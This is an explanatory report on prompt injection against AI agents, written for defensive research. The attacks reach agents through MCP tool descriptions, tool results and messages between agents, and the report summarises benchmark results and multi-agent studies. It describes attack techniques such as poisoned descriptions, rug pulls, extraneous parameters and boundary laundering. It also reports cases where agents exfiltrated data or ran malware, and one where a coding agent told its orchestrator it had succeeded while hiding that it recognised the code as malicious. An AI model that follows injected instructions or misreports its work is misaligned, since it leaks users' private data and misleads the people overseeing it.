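# Prompt injection through tool descriptions and peer agents, and how far sandboxes, allowlists and egress proxies limit it

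## How an agent reads tools and other agents, and how its data can leave

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a file reader, a search engine or an email program, in a loop until it finishes. Tool descriptions, tool results and messages from other agents all reach the model as text. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if its user or developer had written it. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone directly tricks a model into embarrassing behaviour. The victim of prompt injection is usually the user. An attacker who plants the right text may get the agent to send private data to someone with no right to it, which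 security engineers call exfiltration.

For example, a purchasing manager might ask an assistant to compare a supplier's new quote with the current contract, convert the prices to euros and check the news about the supplier. The contract and the quote are in a private folder. The assistant has two tool servers. The company's IT staff run the document server, which reads files from that folder and sends email. The manager installed the currency server, which a stranger published. The assistant delegates the news search to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own conversation and web access.

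### One task, step by step

Both servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents discover and call tools that separate programs offer. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported in July that developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. Despite the name, an MCP server is usually a program on the user's own computer, as Willison (2025) points out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*. The application that the manager sees is the host. It creates a separate client for each server, and each client talks only to its own server. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers; the host keeps the history and enforces the boundaries.

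Before the model can use any tools, each client sends its server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of tool definitions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each definition contains a unique name, a plain-language description and a schema that specifies the parameters the tool accepts. Parameters can have their own descriptions. The host then merges the definitions from all its servers into a single registry for the model, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains. The July 2026 version of the protocol dropped the opening handshake that used to precede the `tools/list` exchange but kept the exchange.

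Next the host assembles a prompt. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a system message, the tool definitions (including those from MCP servers) and the developer's instructions come before the user's request (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, in the order system, developer, user, assistant. Anthropic's API builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions and any system prompt the developer supplies (Anthropic, *Define tools*). The stranger's description of the currency converter can therefore end up beside the developer's instructions.

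The model receives all this as tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and produces more tokens. Its output is either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests the file reader with the contract's filename. The client sends this to the document server as a `tools/call` request, and the server returns the text of the contract. The host then appends the text to the prompt and runs the model again. Later rounds request the quote, then a currency conversion, and so on. According to Bolin, an agent can make hundreds of calls in one turn. Text added in the first round stays in the prompt for every later round unless the host condenses the conversation to save space.

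The assistant starts the sub-agent with another call, in which it writes a task. The agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools, then opens a new conversation with that task as a user message. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in current coding agents. The sub-agent runs its own loop over search results and news pages, then sends back a report, which the assistant receives as text, much like the currency server's answer.

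### Why the model has no reliable mark for instructions

Database engineers solved a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into, say, a web form and the database runs it. With parameterised queries, the programmer fixes the command first and passes the user's input separately, so the database can never interpret the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no comparable way to separate instructions from data, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. On this view, training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking the data for it, imposes a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and a complete fix may never come.

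Role labels influence which instructions a model follows, but the effect varies between models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with conflicting system and user messages. Some tended to obey the system message, others tended to obey the user message, and in others the channel made no difference. In the Gemma-4 family, the system message had more influence in larger models. The conflicts concerned formatting, wording and style, so the pattern may not carry over to requests with security consequences.

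In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the trace that the tag leaves. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags. The model seems to infer who is speaking mostly from the style of the text, which an attacker controls. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

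Even with better labels, it would still be unclear what to label. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) notes that a message is not inherently an instruction or data. For example, an email is data when the user wants a summary of it, but the same kind of message can carry a directive in another context. Tool descriptions are especially hard to classify because their purpose is to steer the model. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that some tools' descriptions state how long stored data will last, so that the model can take this into account. A filter that removed every instruction from every description would also remove the useful ones.

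Some researchers are trying to build the missing distinction between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the numerical representation of each data token, so that a word in a document is represented differently from the same word in an instruction. Models with this change separated instructions from data better and were more robust on prompt injection benchmarks. This is some evidence that the problem is not a fixed property of language models, but the change does not guarantee protection, and someone still has to decide whether a third party's tool description counts as data.

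### Three entry points

Injected text can reach the assistant through a tool description, a tool result or a message from a peer agent, which is any other agent whose output the assistant reads.

Tool descriptions reach the agent first. Tool poisoning is prompt injection in a tool description, and it is easier to hide because the model sees the full text, which the host does not normally display to the user. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports that MCP puts no limit on a description's length or content, and that frameworks copy it into the context word for word.

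The poisoned tool doesn't have to run to do harm. *Jumping the line*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that the client adds the tool's description to the context when it connects to the server. From then on, the text can affect anything the model does, including its calls to other servers. Suppose both of the manager's documents turn out to be in euros, so nobody needs the converter. Its description is still in the prompt when the assistant opens the contract. If the stranger put instructions about files or email in there, the model may carry them out with the company's own trusted tools. The attack passes through the model without the two servers ever exchanging a message, so the isolation between them is technically intact.

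A human check offers limited protection here. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but in this case the host would show the manager a request to approve a call to the company's email tool, which looks legitimate. An early review of the descriptions can also miss an attack, because a server may change its list of tools later. Willison cites Elena Cross's warning about a "rug pull", in which a tool looks safe when the user approves it and later changes its own definition without notice.

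A tool result enters the context only after a call, and it can carry an attack even if the server that returns it isn't malicious. If the supplier has hidden text in the quote, the company's file reader will return that text along with the prices. The attacker only has to get a document into the folder, without persuading anyone to install software. Shaikh and Montaruli link each kind of MCP text to a stage of the agent's work. Tool descriptions affect the model while it plans, parameter descriptions while it fills in the arguments of a call, and results while it decides what to do next.

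Unlike an ordinary tool result, a peer agent's message has already passed through another model. Hidden text on a news page might redirect the sub-agent, or the sub-agent might repeat the text in its report without acting on it, and the manager's assistant might then follow it. The assistant has some reason to trust the report because it commissioned the work, and a summary can easily omit which page each sentence came from. Shaikh and Montaruli make cross-agent injection one of the 25 classes in their taxonomy.

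### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

In each of these cases, the assistant has permission to read the contract and the attacker does not. Computer security named this pattern after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at a commercial timesharing company. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had its own permission to write in its home directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

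Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, with no way to specify which one applied to which file. Checking filenames would not have helped much, because the compiler would have needed a growing list of every sensitive file. Hardy favoured capabilities, which both identify a file and authorise the program to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

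David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers could rewrite Hardy's compiler to keep its two authorities apart, but the assistant mixes the manager's request, the stranger's description and the news report in one context before it produces a call, and the call does not record which text prompted it. David C therefore wants developers to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. A rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista is that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party.

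A confused agent can leak data when it has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The purchasing assistant has all three. The contract is private, and the currency server's description, the quote and the news pages are untrusted. The assistant can send data out by email or in the arguments of a currency request, which whoever runs that server can see. If the assistant has put contract details into the sub-agent's task, they can also leave in a web address that the sub-agent requests. Willison adds image loads and links that a user might click, and considers the possible ways out almost limitless.

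Removing any one ingredient breaks the chain, but users who mix tools from several sources can easily reassemble it. In March, the protocol's developers wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that risk depends on the whole session, so a tool that searches email is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. MCP lets servers attach hints to their tools, for instance that a tool is read-only. But a dishonest server can attach false hints, and the developers leave any guarantee against exfiltration to network controls and sandboxing.

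### Restricting what the agent can reach

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. It constrains only what runs inside it. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox applies to the command-line tool that Codex provides, while tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

An allowlist names the permitted destinations or operations, and the system refuses everything else. The purchasing assistant's list might contain the company's mail server, the currency service and a few news sites.

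An egress proxy applies the network policy to all outbound traffic, which must pass through it. Proxies differ in how much they inspect, from the destination's name to the content of a request.

These controls can affect whether private data leaves after an injection, but not whether the injected text redirects the agent, because they do not change how the model reads text. Accounts of attacks tend to conflate these two questions. Suppose the currency server's description redirects the assistant, and the assistant tries to post the contract to an unknown website. The injection has worked, but the allowlist still prevents the leak. If the assistant instead puts the contract terms into a currency request, they travel through a permitted channel, and a check on the destination alone will let them pass.

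An attack success rate may likewise show that an agent acted for the attacker without showing that a secret got out. Shaikh and Montaruli sorted the test cases they counted as successful attacks by type of evidence. In 64.9% of cases, the evidence was a tool call that the agent had dispatched for the attacker, and in 23.0% it was confirmed contact with the attacker's network address. They verified that the secret itself had got out in the remaining 12.1%.

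## Benchmark experiments with poisoned tool descriptions

Published attack success rates for poisoned tool descriptions range from below 1% to above 90%. Studies differ in the models and attacks they test and in what they count as success. Suppose the currency converter's description tells the purchasing assistant to send the supplier's contract to an outside address. The model complies if it writes a tool call that would send the contract there. The call executes if the host dispatches it and the tool runs. Confirming exfiltration requires finding the contract at the receiving end.

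### MCPTox: the calls a model writes

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025), the first large benchmark for tool poisoning, tested whether models follow instructions in poisoned tool descriptions. The researchers used language models to draft 1,348 test cases around 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, then reviewed the cases by hand. (The paper's breakdown of the cases by type adds up to 1,497, so the exact number is unclear.) Each case pairs an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. The researchers put the poisoned tool into the system prompt next to the server's real tools, gave the model the request, and recorded which tools it called and with what arguments.

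An attack counted as a success only when the model called one of the legitimate tools to do what the poisoned description asked. The average success rate was 36.5% across 20 model settings, some of which were the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. Attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. Most of the attacks that failed did so because the model carried on with the user's request.

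In 18.9% of the failures, however, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The team scored these calls as failures because the attack was supposed to work through legitimate tools, whose calls look less suspicious. An attacker who runs the poisoned server might still benefit, since the server receives whatever the model puts in the call.

The most successful descriptions, at 46.7% on average, altered an argument in a call the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email. Descriptions that made the model call a different tool succeeded in 36.7% of cases when the user wanted the poisoned tool's function, and in 26.7% when the user wanted something else. Wang and colleagues suggest that an altered argument is harder for the model to detect because the call still matches the request.

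MCPTox also tested whether older benchmarks could stand in for its own. One of them, InjecAgent, places malicious instructions in tool results. Moving those instructions into tool descriptions gave an attack success rate of 0.1% against Qwen3-8B with reasoning, compared with 41.8% for MCPTox's own attacks. The paper attributes the low rate to the fact that a tool result stands out as the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many. A model's score on poisoned tool results is therefore weak evidence of how it handles poisoned descriptions.

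Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their data for the Qwen3 family support part of this. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate at every model size, for example from 14.0% to 41.8% in the 8-billion-parameter model. But the rate did not rise consistently with size. With reasoning on, it was 41.8% at 8 billion parameters, 27.1% at 14 billion, 58.5% at 32 billion and 50.6% at 235 billion.

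The test ended with the model's output. In a working system, the file might not exist, the tool might reject the argument, or the user might decline the call. The 72.8% success rate against o1-mini therefore doesn't show how often, if ever, the model leaked data.

### MCP Security Bench: planning, invocation and response

Zhang, Li and colleagues went further in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (October 2025) by running the tools. They combined 65 user tasks with 304 working tools and 405 malicious variants to make 2,000 attack instances, and tested ten models. They judged each attack by examining the agent's workspace afterwards, for instance to see whether sensitive data had changed. MSB therefore measured more than compliance, although Shaikh and Montaruli describe earlier MCP benchmarks as measuring compliance alone.

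The benchmark covers planning, invocation (when the model fills in a call's parameters) and response handling. Instructions in a tool description, which act during planning, succeeded in 20.21% of instances on average. At the response stage, the average was 45.69% for a result that impersonated the user, 39.21% for a false error message and 20.00% for a poisoned document retrieved by a benign tool. The overall average, which includes seven combinations of methods, was 40.35%.

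The highest rate for any single method, 76.50%, came at the invocation stage, where a malicious tool asks for a parameter that it doesn't need. In the published example, the parameter is the name of the language model, which is not very sensitive. A model that supplies its own name might still withhold more sensitive information, such as the terms of a contract. Training a model to recognise injected instructions may not help much against this kind of attack, because the attack adds a parameter rather than a suspicious instruction.

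A single score hides large differences between entry points. GPT-5 followed instructions in descriptions 48.85% of the time and supplied unneeded parameters 98.75% of the time, but it obeyed a result that impersonated the user in only 0.33% of instances. For description injection alone, the models ranged from 0% for Llama 3.3 70B to 66.89% for Claude 4 Sonnet. (The paper's introduction mentions a peak success rate of 75.83%, but the highest average for any model in its results is 60.94%, for DeepSeek-V3.1.)

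A model may also resist an attack because it is bad at using tools. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest average attack success rate, 19.74%, but it completed only 34.10% of the user tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the share of tasks that a model completes under attack by the share of attacks that fail:

Net Resilient Performance = task completion under attack × (1 − attack success rate)

Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.37% on this measure. GPT-5 scored highest, at 52.99%, by completing 84.33% of tasks with an attack success rate of 37.17%. Zhang and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, report that stronger models tend to be more vulnerable. GPT-5 is an exception, with the second-highest task completion rate but a below-average attack success rate.

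Adding a classifier that blocks risky tool calls led to the same trade-off. The average attack success rate fell from 40.35% to 28.69%, but task completion also fell, from 56.50% to 48.91%. The combined measure rose by only 1.18 percentage points.

### A receiver at the attacker's address

Zhang and colleagues judged attacks from inside the workspace, and Shaikh and Montaruli added a receiver outside it. Between 22 and 24 July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios in 12 configurations, running each combination once for a total of 9,720 trials. They call all 12 configurations frameworks, but one is a baseline that uses OpenAI's API without a framework.

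In each trial the agent, much like the purchasing assistant, connected to two MCP servers: a legitimate one with three file tools and two tools for web requests, and a malicious one with the poisoned tools. The researchers planted a file in the workspace with a unique marker, which served as the secret. They ran a "canary" server that logged every incoming request in place of an attacker's website. They then gave the agent a harmless task.

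An attack counted as successful if either of two tests was positive. The intent test checked whether any call the agent dispatched contained the canary server's address or the secret, or read the planted file. It used the malicious server's log as well as the transcript, because some frameworks obscure tool names in their transcripts. The execution test checked whether the canary server logged a request during the trial. Despite its name, the intent test is stricter than MCPTox, because it does not count calls that the model wrote but the framework never dispatched.

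Shaikh and Montaruli reviewed 1,259 transcripts by hand, and their verdicts agreed with those of the automatic tests. When they repeated the whole experiment, the overall success rate changed by 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of individual trials had the same outcome.

### What the 22.9% contains

Of the 9,720 trials, 237 ended in errors. The researchers skipped another 268, mostly because four frameworks could not run GPT-5.5. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the remaining 9,215 judged trials, or 22.9%.

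| Strongest evidence in the trial | Trials | Share of judged trials |
|---|---|---|
| The canary server received the secret | 255 | 2.8% |
| The canary server received a request without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The agent dispatched a call for the attacker, but the canary server received nothing | 1,371 | 14.9% |
| All successful attacks | 2,113 | 22.9% |

The canary server received something in 742 trials, or 8.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli call these trials evidence of real network exfiltration, but the server received the secret in only 255 of them. The headline rate is about eight times the rate of confirmed exfiltration.

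Nearly all of the calls in the other 1,371 attacks had no route to the canary server, so it doesn't follow that the agents or frameworks stopped those attacks. In 290 trials the evidence was a read of the planted file, which involves no network traffic. In 1,067 trials the agent put the canary server's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. These tools were stubs that recorded the call and returned a placeholder answer without making a web request. Only the two web tools on the legitimate server could reach the canary server. In the remaining 14 trials, the agent called tools that the scenario did not allow.

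The 2.8% rate may therefore be well below what a real attacker would achieve. A call to a stub is a call to the attacker's server, so any private data in its arguments would already have leaked. The published breakdown doesn't separate stub calls that contained the secret from those that contained only the address, so the delivery rate could be anywhere from 2.8%, if none of the 1,067 stub calls contained the secret, to 14.3%, if all of them did.

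The figures also come from agents with unrestricted outbound network access. Shaikh and Montaruli mention no egress proxy or network allowlist between the agent and the canary server, so the gap between 22.9% and 8.1% does not indicate how much such controls would prevent.

Success also varied with where the instruction was placed. The class labelled "parameter binding" had the highest rate, 51.9%, but it has only 208 judged trials, about as many as a single scenario produces. Still, parameters were a weak point in all three benchmarks. Direct poisoning of descriptions succeeded in 27.2% of 5,359 trials and accounted for most of the successes. Instructions written in invisible characters failed in all 209 trials.

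### Whether the framework matters

Nine of the twelve frameworks had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The bare OpenAI interface, one of the nine, was at 25.3%, so the other eight added little or no protection on average. A statistical test found no evidence of a difference among the nine (p = 0.91), though the result is only descriptive because every framework was tested with the same models and scenarios. The similar rates are consistent with the paper's audit of the frameworks' code, which found no intentional defence against tool poisoning.

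Two frameworks had lower attack success rates for incidental reasons. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, refuses to load two tools with the same name, and in 14 of the 45 scenarios the malicious tool shared a name with a legitimate one. The agent therefore stopped before the model had read anything in 250 trials, which the researchers scored as resistance. Without those trials, the attack succeeded in 123 of 492, or 25%, which is within the range of the other nine frameworks.

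Shaikh and Montaruli's own code also affected this comparison. Five other frameworks would have failed or dropped one of the tools when two names collided. For those five, the researchers merged the tool lists and kept the malicious version. Some of these frameworks might have had lower rates too with their default behaviour.

AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, and no request reached the canary server in any of its trials. The models still generated the malicious calls, but AG2's executor, which carries out calls, rarely completed the outbound one. The paper warns against choosing AG2 for its security, because the same call would go through if the tools were connected differently.

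Smolagents was at the other extreme, with 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code and has the model write code to call them. Shaikh and Montaruli believe that this bypasses safety training, which uses more conventional tool definitions.

The averages hide real differences between frameworks for some models, and a framework that is safer with one model may be no safer with another. Across the nine similar frameworks, the attack success rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points, and the median variation for a model was 10.2 points.

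Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. They tested seven clients, including Claude Desktop and Cline, and used the same model in all but one. Security outcomes differed between clients, and five of the seven had no static check on tool descriptions. The experiment shows that the client can matter, but they varied the model too little to show which matters more. They tested finished applications, which may have their own approval dialogs and checks, whereas Shaikh and Montaruli tested the libraries developers use to build applications.

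### Whether newer models solve the problem

In Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, the attack's success rate depended far more on the model than on the framework. The attack succeeded in 245 of 493 judged trials (49.7%) with Amazon Nova Pro and in 2 of 465 (0.4%) with Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 was in between, at 12.4%.

Anthropic's models improved from one generation to the next. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 (1.5%) and Sonnet 5 (1.9%) were all below 2%, while the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were at 12.5% and 14.5%. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 trials (42%), citing the poisoned description. In MCPTox, every model refused less than 3% of the time, but the comparison is rough because that benchmark used different cases.

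Other developers' models did not follow this pattern. The attack success rate was 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 and 43.7% for its successor, Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that a company's investment in alignment predicts resistance better than a model's size or age. That is plausible, but they did not measure that investment.

In 4 of the 10 trials in which the attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but made the call anyway. A monitor that checked only whether the model's commentary recognised the attack would have marked these trials as safe.

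The lowest rates don't show that the problem is solved, partly because the researchers never measured how well the agents worked without an attack. An agent that rarely managed to call any tool would look secure. DeepSeek-R1's attack success rate was 70.9% in MCPTox but 3.6% here. The gap could come from the newer test's different scenarios and its requirement that a call be dispatched, but it could also mean that the model used its tools poorly in these frameworks.

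Fable 5's result depends on how errors are counted. Of the 237 errors, 68 came from Fable 5 in two frameworks, where the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model produced any output. Shaikh and Montaruli excluded these trials. The attack success rate remains 0.4% if the blocks count as resistance, but rises to 13.5% if they count as successful attacks. The higher figure is a worst case, since a blocked request leaks nothing, but the experiment doesn't show what the model would have done without the filter.

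Shaikh and Montaruli also tested every model on the same fixed set of 45 scenarios, which they drew from published techniques. They acknowledge that some models may have been trained on similar attacks. A good score may therefore show only that a model resists familiar attacks, whereas a real attacker can keep changing the text until an attack works.

Other 2026 results with fixed or optimised descriptions are much less reassuring. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), the five most capable models carried out the malicious instruction in over 89% of cases, though the models included the older GPT-4o. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) used an automatic optimiser to write the descriptions. Its attacks succeeded 83.23% of the time on average and 92.13% of the time on GPT-5, which was not used in the optimisation. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose the malicious tool over a benign one,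 which need not expose any private data.

### Adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker revises an attack in response to what the model does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of this kind in 2026, a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The injections were in tool results, files and web pages, so the findings apply to tool descriptions only indirectly.

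These rates are lower than the benchmark results, but they have a different denominator. Participants could try out an attack many times before submitting it for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. Of the 67,634 submissions, 8,648 (12.8%) succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final answer. However, attackers could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

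Anthropic's September 2026 system card, the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1, gives results for both fixed and adaptive attacks. With a fixed set of attacks derived from the Gray Swan competitions, the chance of a successful attack on a coding task within 15 attempts was 0.3%. For adaptive attacks, Anthropic used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. With 200 attempts at each scenario and no safeguards specific to prompt injection, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic warns that fixed datasets can give a false sense of security.

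Fable 5 resisted poisoned tool descriptions slightly better than Sonnet 5 in the July experiment, but the adaptive test reversed that order. Shade's attacks succeeded 9.70% of the time against Fable 5, breaking 31 scenarios, and 0.3% of the time against Sonnet 5, breaking 7. Shade's injections were not in tool descriptions, and Fable 5's result includes requests that Anthropic's filters had rerouted to the older Opus 4.8. Even so, a ranking from one kind of test may not hold for another.

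A low success rate per attempt can still matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 45%. Shade broke only 17.5% of the scenarios with Sonnet 5, so its successes must have been concentrated in a few of them. An attacker who found one of these scenarios would succeed much more often than the average suggests.

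Rates from different versions of the test are also hard to compare. In June, Anthropic reported a Shade success rate of 0.45% for Claude Mythos 5, which has the same core model as Fable 5. Rerouting requests to Opus 4.8 could explain only part of the difference from September's 9.70%, because Opus 4.8's own rate in June was 7.03%. Shade had probably become a stronger attacker in the meantime.

Safeguards around the model reduced attack success rates but did not always stop every attack. With probes that inspect tool results for injections, Shade's success rate against Fable 5 fell from 9.70% to 2.42%, but it still succeeded at least once in 20 of the 40 scenarios. In Anthropic's June test of browser agents, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards, 6.5% with the safeguards then in use and 0% with an updated set. Anthropic developed the updated safeguards in response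 to those results and tested them on the same 129 scenarios, so the 0% result is weaker evidence of how well they would stop new attacks.

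## Laboratory studies of messages between agents

An agent can follow instructions from a web page it never opened if another agent passes them on. In the purchasing example, the sub-agent that searches the news cannot access the contract folder or email, but the assistant that requested the search can access both. An instruction hidden on a news page is therefore much more useful to an attacker once it reaches the assistant in the sub-agent's report.

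### How injected text travels

The sub-agent might repeat the instruction in its report, or it might obey the instruction and report a false result. Either way, the assistant receives text in the sub-agent's usual style, and style is the cue that models seemed to rely on most in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

Injected text can also pass from the assistant to a sub-agent, because a sub-agent receives its task as a user message. If the assistant quotes the news report in a task for another sub-agent, text that the assistant received as a tool result reaches that sub-agent as instructions from its user.

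Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with GPT-5.2 in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and call it "boundary laundering". Their system had a database agent, a messaging agent and an orchestrator, which divides up a task and delegates the parts. Each agent ran under CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the agent's actions. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the orchestrator made the same plans as they did without the injection. But the planted instruction survived the summarising, and the orchestrator put the summary into the messaging agent's task. Every agent followed its own rules, but the messaging agent treated the instruction as part of that task and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

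An attacker may also be able to influence which peer an agent consults. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, agents advertise themselves with "cards" that contain a name and a description, as tool listings do. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and Gemini Pro a set of flight-booking requests and a list of cards. When two cards differed mainly in tone, the models chose the more positive one about 98% of the time.

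### Experiments from 2024 and 2025

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested injected text containing an instruction for each agent to pass it on. They simulated a chain of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which one agent read an email, a PDF or a web page and the others refined the answer. To steal data, the attack had to compromise at least three agents: the one that read the outside content, one that could open a file of personal records, and one that could write code to send the records out.

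The attack's success depended on how much of the conversation each agent could see. When agents shared a message history, the injected text did not always need to copy itself. For data theft in longer chains, a version without self-copying did slightly better, because copying was an extra step the agents could get wrong. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often, but the version without self-copying had difficulty spreading past two agents.

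GPT-4o ignored the injected text more often than GPT-3.5 did. But when it followed the injection, it copied the text more accurately and carried out the malicious task more reliably, so the attack succeeded more often against GPT-4o overall. Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town whose agents talked in pairs. In a town of ten, text that started with one agent reached all of them in about five rounds if it also made the agents' memory system rate it as important, and died out if it didn't.

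In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) used web pages and files that imitated error messages, instead of self-copying text. An orchestrator relies on its sub-agents' error messages to decide what to do next. When a sub-agent relayed the false error, the orchestrator tried to resolve it by having another agent run the attacker's code. The researchers describe the sub-agents as confused deputies that launder the attacker's request, making it look like the output of a trusted agent.

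The tests covered three frameworks with models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation. Attacks through a web page succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the orchestrator. (For one framework, AutoGen, simple averages of the paper's rates for individual models are higher, at 67% to 77%.) Three older injection templates almost never worked in the same systems, so a model that resists familiar injections may still act on a plausible error report. When the goal was to send out personal data, attacks succeeded 3% to 65% of the time, depending on the models and on whether the attack came from a web page or a local file.

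The transcripts also show several runs in which the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to make 18 models install malware in three ways: by asking directly, by hiding the request in a document that the agent retrieved, and by having a peer agent read the document and pass the command on. The direct request worked on 17 models (94.4%), the hidden request on 15 (83.3%) and the peer's request on all 18. The researchers conclude that language models treat peer agents as inherently trustworthy.

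Each percentage is the share of models counted as vulnerable, meaning they ran the malware in at least one of up to 18 trials, so a model that complied once counts the same as one that always complied. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 account for the difference between the document and peer percentages.

The conditions also differed in more than the sender. The receiving agent's sole job was to execute what its peer sent, and it received the bare command without the persuasive text that surrounded it in the document. The researchers deliberately used minimal system prompts without detailed security instructions. The experiment shows that an agent whose job is to obey a peer will probably do so, which is a real weakness in that design, but it doesn't establish that models generally trust other agents more than they trust people.

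Two later studies, however, suggest limits to models' trust in one another. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models questions after showing them answers attributed to friends, human experts or other language models. The models followed the human experts more than they followed other models, even when the experts were wrong. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), agents in three-member teams typically checked a peer's claim before acting on it. In both studies the peers offered information rather than commands, so neither result rules out that agents would obey a peer's commands in a system like Lupinacci and colleagues'.

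### Newer models

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether access control would stop this kind of attack. Its orchestrator could call a database agent and an email agent. The database had a public table of employees and a private table with their social security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only for a privileged user.

The attacker, who lacked that privilege, planted an instruction in the public table. When a privileged user asked a harmless question, such as which department someone worked in, the database agent read the instruction and fetched the private numbers. It passed them to the orchestrator with a request to forward them, and the orchestrator had the email agent send them out. In this three-agent version of Hardy's confused deputy, the access control worked as intended, because the user was entitled to the numbers.

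Naik and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the attacker's email address, which makes their results unusually direct evidence of exfiltration. They ran 3,000 trials on each of five models from the 2025 generation. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4 leaked the data in response to at least one attack.

The best evidence on more recent models comes from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who adapted AgentDojo, an established prompt injection benchmark, for teams of agents. They divided its tools among two to four specialised sub-agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 injected cases on each model. The table shows the results without CaMeL and the share of ordinary tasks each model completed without an attack.

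| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |

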